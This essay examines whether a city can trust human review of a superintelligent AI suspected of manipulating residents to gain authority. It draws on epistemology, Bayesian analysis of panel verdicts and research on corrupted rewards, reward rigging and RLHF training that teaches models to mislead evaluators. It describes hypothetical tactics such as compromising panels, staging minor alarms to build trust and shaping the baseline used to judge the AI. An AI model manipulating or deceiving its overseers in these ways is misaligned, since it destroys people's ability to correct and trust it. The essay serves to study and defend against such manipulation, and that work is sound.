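Multiplying also exaggerates the loss of confidence, because an estimate of one's own reliability can be too low as well as too high. Someone who thinks she is right 90% of the time, but admits that the true figure is equally likely to be 85% or 95%, should still expect to be right 90% of the time.

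This last reply works best for honest mistakes. If the AI has shaped the panels, it has presumably pushed their errors in its own favor, so the city can't expect the errors to cancel out. There is also no reason for the doubts to shrink, since the second panel is about as likely to be compromised as the first.

Hume also describes checks that do work. A mathematician becomes more confident each time he goes over his proof, and more confident still when his friends approve of it. Merchants organize their accounts in a way that makes the totals more reliable than the accountant's skill alone would. These checks help because a person who makes a slip the first time probably won't make the same one again, and his friends probably won't either. If one AI has given every panel the same blind spot, the second panel only repeats the first. The city then has no reason to become more confident, though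 it also has no reason to let its confidence fall toward zero.

Hume knew that people don't lose all their beliefs. He thought this was because the reasoning becomes strained and unnatural after the first couple of steps and stops having much effect on what they believe. This is probably true of panels too, but it only explains why people stop doubting and doesn't give them a good reason to stop. An AI with something to hide would benefit if the city got tired of checking after the second panel.

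### A panel that vouches for itself

Suppose the city abandons the chain and asks the panel to check itself. The panel reviews forty of its earlier rulings, judges them all correct, and concludes that it is reliable.

Alston coined the term "epistemic circularity" for this kind of reasoning, which relies on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. His main example is the senses. Someone could test whether people's eyes are reliable by checking their reports of a goldfinch outside a kitchen window, but he would have to look out of the window to do it. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

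The argument doesn't assume its conclusion, because its premises are about goldfinches and trees, and none of them states that eyesight is reliable. But people have to rely on eyesight to accept those premises. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source, and he thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

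Alston also thinks that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing that there is a goldfinch in front of her if her experience leads her to believe it in the usual way and she has no strong reason to think otherwise. She doesn't have to prove beforehand that her eyes work. She can therefore collect many such beliefs, find that they were correct, and infer that her eyes are reliable. She can't convince someone who seriously doubts eyesight, because that person won't accept her premises. She also can't achieve what Alston calls full reflective justification, which would require arguing for every premise she uses, and for every premise of those arguments too. Alston thinks that nobody can do this for any belief, but that people can know a great deal without it.

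So if the panel's judgment is sound, its review of the forty rulings could be a good reason for it to trust itself. The city is in a worse position because it doubts the panel, and the argument can't convince a doubter. Even the panel's justification is weaker than that of the person at the window. Alston defines reliability as getting things right in situations people normally encounter, and he says it doesn't have to extend to a world controlled by a demon. A year of conversations with a superintelligence that wants more authority is not a normal situation for human judgment. The person at the window also had no strong reason to distrust her eyes.

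Philosophers disagree about how reassuring Alston's defense of circular arguments is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* observes that most people sense something wrong with such arguments, but that many modern theories of knowledge allow people to learn from them. Patrick Bondy thinks this defense faces important difficulties. Lynch and Silva, in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, point out that Alston himself was uneasy about these arguments, and argue that accepting his view has more serious drawbacks than he realized.

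### When doubt becomes serious

In a 2004 paper, Michael Bergmann tried to distinguish harmless circularity from the harmful kind. On his account, people may use a source to support its own reliability as long as nobody has seriously questioned the source. Once they do, or should, the same reasoning becomes worthless. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs can't answer a person's doubts about her own faculties, but adds that people rarely have such doubts.

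The city has such doubts, or it would not have appointed a panel. But it isn't obvious that every suspicion of an AI is serious enough. Someone might say only that, for all anyone knows, a superintelligence could have altered the panel's judgment. People could say the same about demons, and it would be strange if that possibility alone forced everyone to stop trusting their own judgment.

Residents of the city have much more evidence that their judgment may be compromised. The AI has talked with them for a year, it gains authority if they approve of it, and their opinions have moved in its favor. Much weaker systems have changed experts' choices without making the experts less confident. Together these facts seem serious enough to meet Bergmann's condition. If another town's AI only timed the traffic lights and never discussed its own role, a panel there could reasonably trust itself. Even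 in the city, the evidence casts doubt on only some judgments. Residents have good reason to doubt their sense of what an AI may fairly do to persuade people, but little reason to doubt their ability to count votes.

Bergmann includes people who should have doubts but don't. If he left them out, an AI could make a panel's circular reasoning acceptable just by reassuring the panel.

Doubt can also spread only so far. The philosopher Katia Vavova argues that people should lose confidence in a belief when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. But they need some beliefs to supply that reason. If they set aside everything they believe at once, they have no basis for judging that any of it is mistaken. The argument against the panel relies on evidence that AI can change people's minds without their noticing, and human researchers produced that evidence using human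 judgment. Anyone who distrusts all human judgment has to throw out that evidence too, and then has no particular reason to accept premise 2.

Hume similarly noticed that a sceptic uses reason to attack reason, so the attack gets weaker along with its target. But he didn't think this refuted the sceptic, and it shouldn't reassure the panel either, because having no ground for thinking it is wrong doesn't give the panel a ground for thinking it is right. Vavova's point does give people a reason to keep their doubts specific. It is also a useful reply to an AI that tells residents they can't trust themselves about anything and should ask it instead.

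Self-examination can be more useful than it first appears if the doubts are specific. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* compares three cases. It is foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability. It is dogmatic to trust a witness only because he says he is reliable. But if a witness gives a long and detailed account, people can reasonably use it to judge how reliable he is, as long as they examine it critically, which presumably includes checking whether he contradicts himself.

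The city could question its panel in this way by giving it fifty pairs of cases that differ only in who did the persuading. In one pair, for example, the AI uses a resident's fear of burglary in the first case and a candidate for mayor does the same in the second. If the panel keeps condemning the candidate and excusing the AI, something has gone wrong with its judgment, and the city can tell without an outside standard of fairness. A pass would be less informative, because the AI might have lowered the panel's standards for everyone, and the panel would then excuse the candidate too.

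*What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with some qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to evaluate its own reliability. The basic problem may just be that the source is questionable, in which case the city faces no further problem when a panel vouches for itself. A panel too unreliable to trust about itself is also too unreliable to trust about the AI, and the city has to work out how unreliable the panel is.

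### What a clean verdict is worth

Premise 3 treats trust as all or nothing. It is more useful to ask how much a clean verdict should change the city's mind.

Suppose first that the AI did manipulate residents. The panel could still return a clean verdict in two ways. The AI may have compromised the panel, with probability *c*, in which case we assume for simplicity that the panel always clears the AI. Or the panel may be sound, with probability 1 − *c*, but miss the manipulation, which a sound panel does with probability *m*. The probability of a clean verdict is therefore *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*.

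Now suppose that the AI behaved well. The panel will clear it unless it raises a false alarm, which has a probability of *f*, so the probability of a clean verdict is 1 − *f*. Dividing this by the first result gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a clean verdict is if the AI behaved well than if it didn't:

(1 − *f*) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*)

If the ratio is 1, the verdict gives no evidence either way. Suppose a sound panel misses 20% of manipulation and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases without manipulation, and that before the verdict the city thought there was a 30% chance that the AI had manipulated people. The table shows what probability the city should assign to manipulation after the verdict.

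| Chance that the AI compromised the panel, if it manipulated the city | Chance of manipulation after a clean verdict | Chance of manipulation after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 87% |
| 50% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 29% | 41% |
| 100% | 31% | 0% |

When *c* is 90%, a clean verdict only lowers the city's estimate from 30% to 29%. When *c* is 100%, a clean verdict makes the AI look slightly worse, because a sound panel sometimes raises a false alarm and a compromised one never does. A panel that raises no alarm is therefore a little more likely to be compromised. With these figures, a clean verdict counts against the AI once *c* is above about 94%.

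Making the panel more skillful has a limited effect. If *c* is 50%, a panel that never misses anything while it is sound would bring the chance of manipulation down to 18% instead of 21%. Halving *c* without changing the panel's skill would bring it down to 15%. The ratio can't be greater than 1/*c*, however skilled the panel is, so a panel with an even chance of being compromised can at most double the city's odds against manipulation.

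This may not be enough to act on. Suppose the city considers it ten times worse to give a manipulator more authority than to refuse it to an honest AI. It should then widen the AI's authority only if the chance of manipulation is below one in eleven, or about 9%. With the figures above, a clean verdict brings the chance that low only if *c* is below 3%. Few people would be that sure about a panel whose members had spent a year talking to a superintelligence.

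Somebody has to estimate *c*, and the AI may have shaped that estimate too, so the regress returns in a milder form. Only the average value of *c* affects the result. A city that thinks *c* could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and 50% on average, should treat the verdict as if it knew that *c* was 50%. Being unsure about *c* therefore doesn't steadily reduce the city's confidence. But the AI could benefit by moving the average. If *c* is really 90% and the AI has persuaded everyone that it is 10%, residents will think that a clean verdict has lowered the chance of manipulation to 11%, when they should still put it at 29%.

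### What an alarm is worth

Alarms keep their value as evidence much better than clean verdicts do. If the AI manipulated the city, the panel raises an alarm only if it is uncompromised and notices the manipulation, which has a probability of (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*). If the AI behaved well, the probability of an alarm is *f*. With *c* at 50%, an alarm is therefore eight times as likely if the AI manipulated the city than if it behaved well, and it raises the chance of manipulation from 30% to 77%. The last row of the table shows zero because a manipulative AI there always compromises the panel, so only panels in cities where the AI behaved well can raise an alarm, and every alarm is false.

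This calculation assumes compromised panels stay quiet, but a manipulator might want an alarm. It could let the panel discover some minor trick, then apologize and stop, so that everyone feels the system works. It could also cause so many alarms that people stop listening. Ordinary false alarms could have the same effect without any manipulation. If the city runs a check every month and 5% of checks on an honest AI raise a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of perfect behavior. After a few such years, residents may assume a real alarm is false.

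If the suspect tricks the panel into accusing it of manipulation, the accusation is true, at least in a general way, since tricking the panel is manipulation. It is more damaging when somebody else causes the alarm. A rival AI, or a human politician who opposes the city's AI, could persuade the panel that an honest campaign was dishonest. Suppose this happens in 20% of cases where the AI behaved well. The overall rate of false alarms then rises from 5% to 24%, and with *c* at 50%, an alarm raises the chance of manipulation only to 42%. So the city has to consider who else has been talking to its panel, and can't assume an accusation is the safe verdict.

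### What the AI could not reach

Premise 1 is probably true. However many instruments the city uses, someone eventually has to read the result, as with the photograph of the goldfinch. But "human judgment" covers many different abilities. Alston mentions a similar difficulty about what to count as a single source. Seeing a tree could count as forming beliefs about trees by sight, about nearby objects by sight, or about the physical world through the senses, and these may not be equally reliable. In the city, deciding whether a campaign was fair and reading the number 62 on a sheet of paper both involve judgment. An AI that has changed how a resident judges fairness has probably not changed how she reads a number.

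The judgment of these twelve panelists about this AI, after this year, also isn't a basic source in Alston's sense, because somebody could compare it with other people's judgments or with their own earlier judgments. Human judgment as a whole may well be basic, since nobody can evaluate it from outside.

Premise 2 is the weakest of the four. The AI may have shaped any one judgment, but it doesn't follow that it may have shaped all of them, just as any lottery ticket may win but they can't all win. Agreement among fifty panels is worthless only if the AI influenced nearly all of them, which is a much stronger claim than that it may have influenced any one. How likely the stronger claim is depends on how the AI spent its year, and it may well be true if the AI talked with every resident every day.

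More importantly, the AI started at a particular time. Suppose it began work in January, and residents had filled in a questionnaire in December about what an AI should be allowed to do to win their support. Nothing the AI did could have changed what they thought when they wrote their answers, so the chain of checks can end with those answers.

The December answers still have to be interpreted when a new case comes up. Suppose most residents wrote that an AI must not exploit people's fears, and in March the AI sent a truthful message about ambulance times to a man who was worried about his heart. Someone has to decide whether this was exploitation, and they will do so after months of conversations with the AI. The AI can influence how people interpret the December answers even though it can't change them.

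It may be unclear when AI influence began. Residents had probably used other AI systems before January, some perhaps from the same company, and had read AI-written text. If an earlier version of the AI had already changed what they thought was fair, the December answers would include that change. The December judgments may also have been foolish, or may not have covered the important question, because nobody then could foresee everything a superintelligence might try. An AI that had read the answers could look for tactics that residents had not mentioned.

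Even so, the starting date changes the kind of question people now have to answer. They can ask whether a December rule covers the AI's campaign, rather than whether the campaign was fair, and then whether the rule in front of them is the one residents wrote. Each question is narrower than the last and presumably harder for the AI to influence, so the doubts could shrink as the reply to Hume requires. If the chances of error are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the city still has about 68% of its confidence after three steps, even on Hume's harsh way of counting. If every question is as open as "was this fair?", the doubts won't shrink and the loss has no such limit.

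Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "certify" means. If it means removing all possible doubt, the premise is true, but Alston's argument suggests that nobody can meet that standard for any belief, including the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the window. If it means giving people some reason to be more confident, the premise is false, because an unchecked panel with *c* at 50% gives the city some reason.

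### How much of the argument survives

Someone who thinks the regress is vicious could accept nearly all of this and still hold that view. A city that is about to hand over authority needs a strong reason to be more confident, and *c* is likely to be highest for the AI systems that it most needs to check. Several checkers help only insofar as they fail independently. Every panel that reads the December answers has been through the same year, so if the AI misled the first panel about what the answers mean, it has probably misled the second in the same way. Theorems about machines that learn from corrupted rewards point to a similar limit. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to destroy any records if it could make residents feel that the old rules were never meant for cases like this one.

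But the argument depends on an ability that nobody has shown the AI would have. The AI would have to distort, in its own favor, every judgment on which any check depends, including routine ones about dates and numbers, without leaving contradictions in the panel's rulings for someone to find. It would also have to do this to every panel that might raise an alarm, because a single real alarm can outweigh a clean verdict. An AI that is very good at changing people's minds about fairness wouldn't obviously be able to make them misread a questionnaire.

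The objection still seems right about a city that can rely only on its residents' present opinions of the AI. Such a city can appoint one panel or fifty, or ask a panel to examine itself, but a clean verdict will provide very little assurance if *c* is high. The regress is then vicious, because further checks never give the city the assurance it wants. A city that can rely on judgments from before January is better off, provided that the questions left for people to answer now are narrow enough. But narrow questions can miss manipulation. A rule against sending any resident more than three messages a week leaves almost nothing to interpret, and an AI could follow it all year while manipulating everyone in the city.

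## What formal models say about correcting corrupted feedback

Computer scientists have studied a problem similar to the city's. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, which means that they act, receive a number called a reward, and adjust their behavior to get more of it. If the reward comes from people the system can influence, the system may get more reward by changing those people than by doing its job better. Several research groups have studied mathematically when a learner in this position can still find out what people really want. The learner in most of their models is an AI, but a city faces many of the same obstacles when it tries to learn from its residents whether a campaign was fair.

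### True and observed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored highly by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

In their model, the true reward *R*(*s*) is how good a situation *s* really is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observed reward *O*(*s*) is the number the AI receives. The corruption function *C* converts the true reward into the observed one, so *O*(*s*) = *C*(*s*, *R*(*s*)). Where feedback is sound, *C* leaves the true reward unchanged. In the lagoon, it turns a true reward of 0 into a high score. In the city, *s* could be a type of campaign, *R*(*s*) the rating residents would give it if nobody had tampered with their judgment, and *O*(*s*) the rating they actually give.

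Suppose residents rate a plain campaign at 0.3 and a frightening one at 0.9. In one possible world these ratings are correct. In another, the true values are 0.7 and 0.1, and corruption has turned them into 0.3 and 0.9. The ratings are the same in both worlds, so a learner that has only the ratings must behave the same way in both. If it chooses the frightening campaign, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.6 in the second. If it chooses the plain one, the reverse happens. It can minimize its worst-case average loss by tossing a coin, which loses 0.3 on average in either world.

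Everitt and colleagues generalize this into a "no free lunch" theorem. They measure a learner's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than a learner that knew which world it was in. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The proof pairs each world with another that looks the same to the learner. The true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so the learner loses in one world whatever it gains in the other. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it would also be the same in both worlds.

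Everitt and colleagues show that an AI can still do almost as badly as possible even when it treats ratings only as evidence about the true reward and has no interest in high ratings for their own sake. This can happen even if only two situations are corrupt, most situations are good and the AI can move freely between them. The AI eventually settles on whichever situation looks best on the evidence, and in some possible world with the same evidence, that situation is corrupt. This is a worst case, and a typical one could be much milder, but it supports Dai's worry that an AI could corrupt its users' values while sincerely trying to serve them.

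### Five observers

The corrupt reward in the lagoon is hard to detect partly because the AI learns the lagoon's reward only while it is there, so it has nothing to check that reward against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider learners that can also get information about a situation's reward while in a different situation. For example, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

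"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that a learner can recover every true reward if it can reach every situation and can observe each situation's reward from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2*q* situations, where *q* is the largest number of situations that could be corrupt.

Suppose five residents judge whether a campaign was fair, and at most two of them are corrupt. The campaign was unfair. The three sound residents say so, and the other two call it fair. Fewer than half the residents are corrupt, so the majority has to be right, because any answer with three votes has the support of at least one sound resident. If the first three residents agree, the city can stop asking. With only four residents, two of them corrupt, the vote could be tied. If three of the five were corrupt, the majority would be wrong, and the city couldn't tell from the votes.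 If the city knew for certain that one particular resident was sound, it could ignore the other four.

The majority will still be right even if the two corrupt residents coordinate their answers or an AI coordinates them. This makes the result stronger than the usual case for asking several people, which relies on their errors being independent.

But someone has to know *q*. A panel of twelve can tolerate five compromised members. If the AI had compromised 17% of residents and the city drew its panel by lot, the chance of drawing six or more compromised members would be about 1%. At 30%, the chance would be 12%, and at 50% it would be 61%. The city can't determine from the votes alone which of these figures applies.

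The theorem also requires every sound observer to give the correct answer, but sound residents often disagree about fairness. It also assumes that corruption is fixed, so the learner can enter a corrupt situation but can't make a sound one corrupt. Everitt and colleagues list corruption that the agent can influence as an open question. In the city, an AI that knew the panel could tolerate five corrupt members would try to compromise a sixth.

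When a learner can't cross-check its feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it choose at random among the situations that look good, instead of choosing the one that looks best. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt and good ones are plentiful, this method can limit average regret to about 0.06, while an ordinary learner's regret could be close to 1. In a small simulation with four good squares and one corrupt square, an ordinary learner observed an average reward of 0.92 but got a true reward of 0.009. The best randomizing learner got a true reward of 0.77. A city could likewise tell its AI to pick at random among well-liked campaigns, but this would help only if few of those campaigns were well liked because they were manipulative.

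### Rigging the lesson

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when an AI has to learn its goal while already pursuing it, and its actions affect what it learns. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each goal the AI might have, based on the full history of what the AI did and observed.

They compare the AI to a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is the easier goal to achieve. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change the goal it should expect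 to end up with. (With several possible goals, this means the average of them, weighted by probability.)

If the parents always agree, the child can only learn the answer, not affect it. This process is uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the world determine the goal, or at least its probability, and the learner's experience is only evidence about those facts.

A process can also be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so it can't rig the process. But when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which one it asks, so the process is still influenceable.

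Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that produces the same goals on average and the same best behavior. This result offers limited reassurance because the counterpart may use goals that nobody would have written down. In the family example, one such goal is one and a half times the banker's goal minus half the doctor's.

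An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a coin toss that decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, with a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the AI can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, without swapping the pieces. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the AI will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

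A worse problem with riggable processes is that they can lead an agent to choose actions that score lower under every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available from the father's answer. An AI that learned its goals from the city in this way might accept services that were worse by everyone's standards if the change also made residents easier to please.

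The AI might also avoid asking. In one simulation, it knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its official goal remained an even mixture of the two careers until it asked. It therefore went for the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, but its true score was −0.1, when it could have been 0.9.

### The judgment people would have given

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a goal written on a note in an envelope. If people tell an AI to pursue the goal that somebody wrote an hour ago, the AI can't influence the goal. If they tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the note itself. The remedy is to tell it to pursue the goal that somebody *would have* written in the next hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI could still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what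 somebody would otherwise have written.

The designers choose a default way for the AI to behave. For each world the AI might be in, they work out what goal it would have learned by following the default, and that becomes its goal. This method turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one.

The city could use this idea to reward the AI according to what residents would have thought of its work if it had never talked to them, which would remove a reason to manipulate them. Or it could ask the panel to apply the standard of fairness that residents would have had by now without the AI. This standard could be better than the one they held the previous December, since residents might have learned something over the year anyway.

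However, the choice of default can determine whose answer counts as correct. In the simulations, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition. When each parent answered at random, the ordinary AI asked the father, who was nearer, and got a true score of 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the AI with the counterfactual goal. If the default had been to walk to the father, the two AIs would have done equally well.

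The remedy also makes it harder for people to change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to prevent rigging have to decide a great deal in advance. For example, if a city keeps the right to correct its AI's goals, the AI has a reason to influence the corrections.

### Whose preferences count

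Even if designers knew exactly how each action would change people, they would still have to decide which version of a person the AI should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose standards for rating the AI can change, partly because of what the AI does. In their example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first one lowers the AI's score by 100 points under Bob's original standards, and each later one raises it by 100 under his new standards. An AI that maximizes the total of his ratings, each made by his standards at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

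Shortening the AI's plans would prevent this, but not influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait. An AI that planned further ahead might avoid clickbait because it would foresee that Bob would stop trusting it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning length is safe in general, then compare eight objectives.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's judgment at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
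| The person's final judgment | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up content |
| The person's initial judgment | Early views become locked in |
| The judgments the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those judgments, and some unwanted influence remains |
| The judgment at each moment, provided that the AI doesn't alter how the person changes | There may be almost nothing the AI can do |
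| The judgment of the next step only | Quick forms of influence remain, and the AI is less capable |
| One judgment chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every judgment the person could come to have, each of which must be at least as well satisfied as with no AI | Inaction may be the only option left |

An AI that serves people's initial judgment gains nothing by changing it, but it can keep them in a life they have come to hate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this by adapting an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet and who would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to detest it. The counterfactual objective has the same flaw, because without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

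The last and most cautious objective in the table permits influence only if every version of the person would accept the result. It permits no influence on Bob, because the version of him that hates conspiracy theories and the version that loves them agree only on leaving him alone.

Carroll and colleagues show these failures by example and don't prove that every possible objective must fail. They are also fairly hopeful in practice, because people often manage, without any theory, to help friends whose wishes are changing. But they point out that changing the story without changing the numbers can make the same influence look good, which seems to be a problem for any purely mathematical test. Suppose the AI persuades Bob to take up running, which he hates until he is used to it and then wouldn't give up. This case and the original could have identical payoffs, so someone who saw only the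 numbers couldn't tell them apart, even though most people would object only to the original.

### Removing the incentive

Designers could try to avoid having to decide which changes are good by giving the AI no reason to cause any of them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. They reward the AI only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

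In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test, an AI tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, which earns 10 points, while the long path earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person were still standing there whatever the AI did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the AI takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the AI takes the short path, because it can still respond to the delicate part of the world, here the person's position, even though it has no reason to interfere with it.

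In the city, the designers would calculate the AI's reward using the opinions residents would have developed under some default behavior. The AI could increase its reward by improving ambulance times but not by making residents less demanding. Armstrong's counterfactual goal is a special case of this method.

An AI without an incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Their method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and the researchers know of no general way to prove stability.

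If residents had good reason to think the designers had removed the incentive, they might put the chance of manipulation at 10% instead of 30% before the panel meets. The panel would still need to check for manipulation, because the working definition also covers accidents.

### Training on human approval

These models describe what could happen to a learner. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it happens in ordinary training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves training a second model to predict which answers people will approve of, then training the main model to produce answers with high predicted approval.

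Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, without saying whether each came from before or after the training. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved.

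The evaluators also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For programs, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. For questions, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% when the training used general ratings of chatbots, and from 42.9% to 58.5% when it used ratings of similar answers. The 58.5% rate is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between right and wrong.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The question-answering models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false answers. The programming models learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. It had found flaws planted by researchers almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these models.

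One weakness of the programming result is that Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They did this because they had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. The substitute copied human approval fairly well, but it also built a known human weakness into the reward. The evaluators also worked under time limits, while the correct answers came from people who had worked on the same questions without one. The experiment therefore shows that training can exploit hurried judgment, but not whether it can exploit careful judgment to the same degree.

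The models were also tiny compared with those of 2026, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but the pressure that produced them probably remains. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues studied newer models and found that people preferred flattering answers, although they measured people's ratings and not the effect of training a model on those ratings.

The models produced answers that suited the evaluators' existing weaknesses, without having altered the evaluators beforehand. This matters for the city because a panel could fail even if the AI had never spoken to any of its members. In the question-answering test with ratings of similar answers, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before the models were trained and 65% afterwards. Suppose an uncompromised panel missed manipulation at those rates, with the same 5% rate of false alarms and 30% initial suspicion as before. A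 clean verdict would lower the chance of manipulation to 16% at the 41% miss rate, but only to 23% at the 65% rate.

### Who chooses the baseline

Each proposed remedy depends on an assumption. Everitt and colleagues assume a safe observer or a limit on the number of corrupt ones. Armstrong and colleagues assume a default behavior, Farquhar and colleagues assume a default action or policy, and Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing. If residents choose these assumptions after a year with the AI, it may have influenced their choice.

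"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for an AI that runs ambulances. Suppose support for wider authority is 62%. If the city had never switched the AI on, services would have been worse and support would have been 44%. If the AI had run the services well but never discussed its own role, support would have been 55%. The AI's influence is therefore 18 points against the first baseline and 7 against the second. An AI that wanted to look innocent would argue for the second baseline, though that baseline might be the right one.

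No one can rerun the year to check these figures. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects their method needs, although a good enough simulation could. Without one, the city has to estimate these effects from old records or from people the AI didn't reach. The best available simulator of the city may well be the AI itself, but if the city asked it what residents would have thought without it, the AI suspected of manipulation would be supplying the baseline used to judge it.

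The panel's own baseline is the support that an AI keeping the agreement would have won. If that was 60%, only 2 points remain to explain. But calculating the baseline requires deciding which arguments an honest AI would have used, which is much the same question the city appointed the panel to answer.

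## Criteria fixed in advance

If a city waits until the end of the year to choose its definition, baseline and default, the AI has a year to influence those choices. The city could instead make them before the AI starts work. In December, residents would write a precommitted criterion, a document that sets out a test for manipulation, a threshold for failing it, a scoring procedure and a consequence. They would seal and date it, and a year later somebody would apply it with as little discretion as possible.

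### A criterion for the city

The document might contain four rules:

1. Next December, the city clerk draws at random 1,000 conversations in which the AI discussed its own authority with a resident.
2. A conversation is a "hit" if the AI misstated its record, raised a fear that the resident had confided in a different conversation, or warned of an urgent danger that the city's service logs do not show.
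3. Two scorers read every conversation separately. If either finds a hit, it counts.
4. If there are more than 20 hits, the proposal to widen the AI's authority lapses for two years, without a vote.

Each rule settles in advance a question that people would otherwise decide after a year of talking to the AI. They can't decide later that only the public speeches matter, that using someone's private fears is good service, or that 34 hits is not many. The last restriction may be the most useful, since almost any number can look acceptable to someone who already likes the AI.

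Fixing the numbers also lets the city calculate error rates beforehand. If an honest AI produced accidental hits in 1% of conversations, it would exceed the threshold less than 0.2% of the time. An AI that used the listed tactics in 3% of conversations would stay at or below it about 3% of the time. These figures assume that the scorers make no mistakes. A panel that relies on its sense of fairness also makes errors, but nobody knows how often.

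Residents can keep the list of tactics secret and still prove that nobody changed it by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the text. Altering even one word would almost certainly change the code. A hash doesn't show how many documents the city sealed, so the city should publish that number too. Otherwise, an official who had sealed ten criteria could reveal whichever one gave the answer he wanted.

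### Evidence from registered studies

Medical researchers have used this method for decades. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes, and a researcher who sees the results before choosing which to feature can often find an encouraging one. Trial registration requires researchers to name the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works, in a public registry beforehand.

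*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

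The registry opened in 2000, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked several possibilities. The later trials did not face noticeably tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Drug companies were involved in nearly all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more common. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later trials may have tested weaker treatments. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so researchers registered them after the work had started. Kaplan and Irvin conclude only that registration "may have contributed" to the change.

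Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, not far from the earlier 57%.

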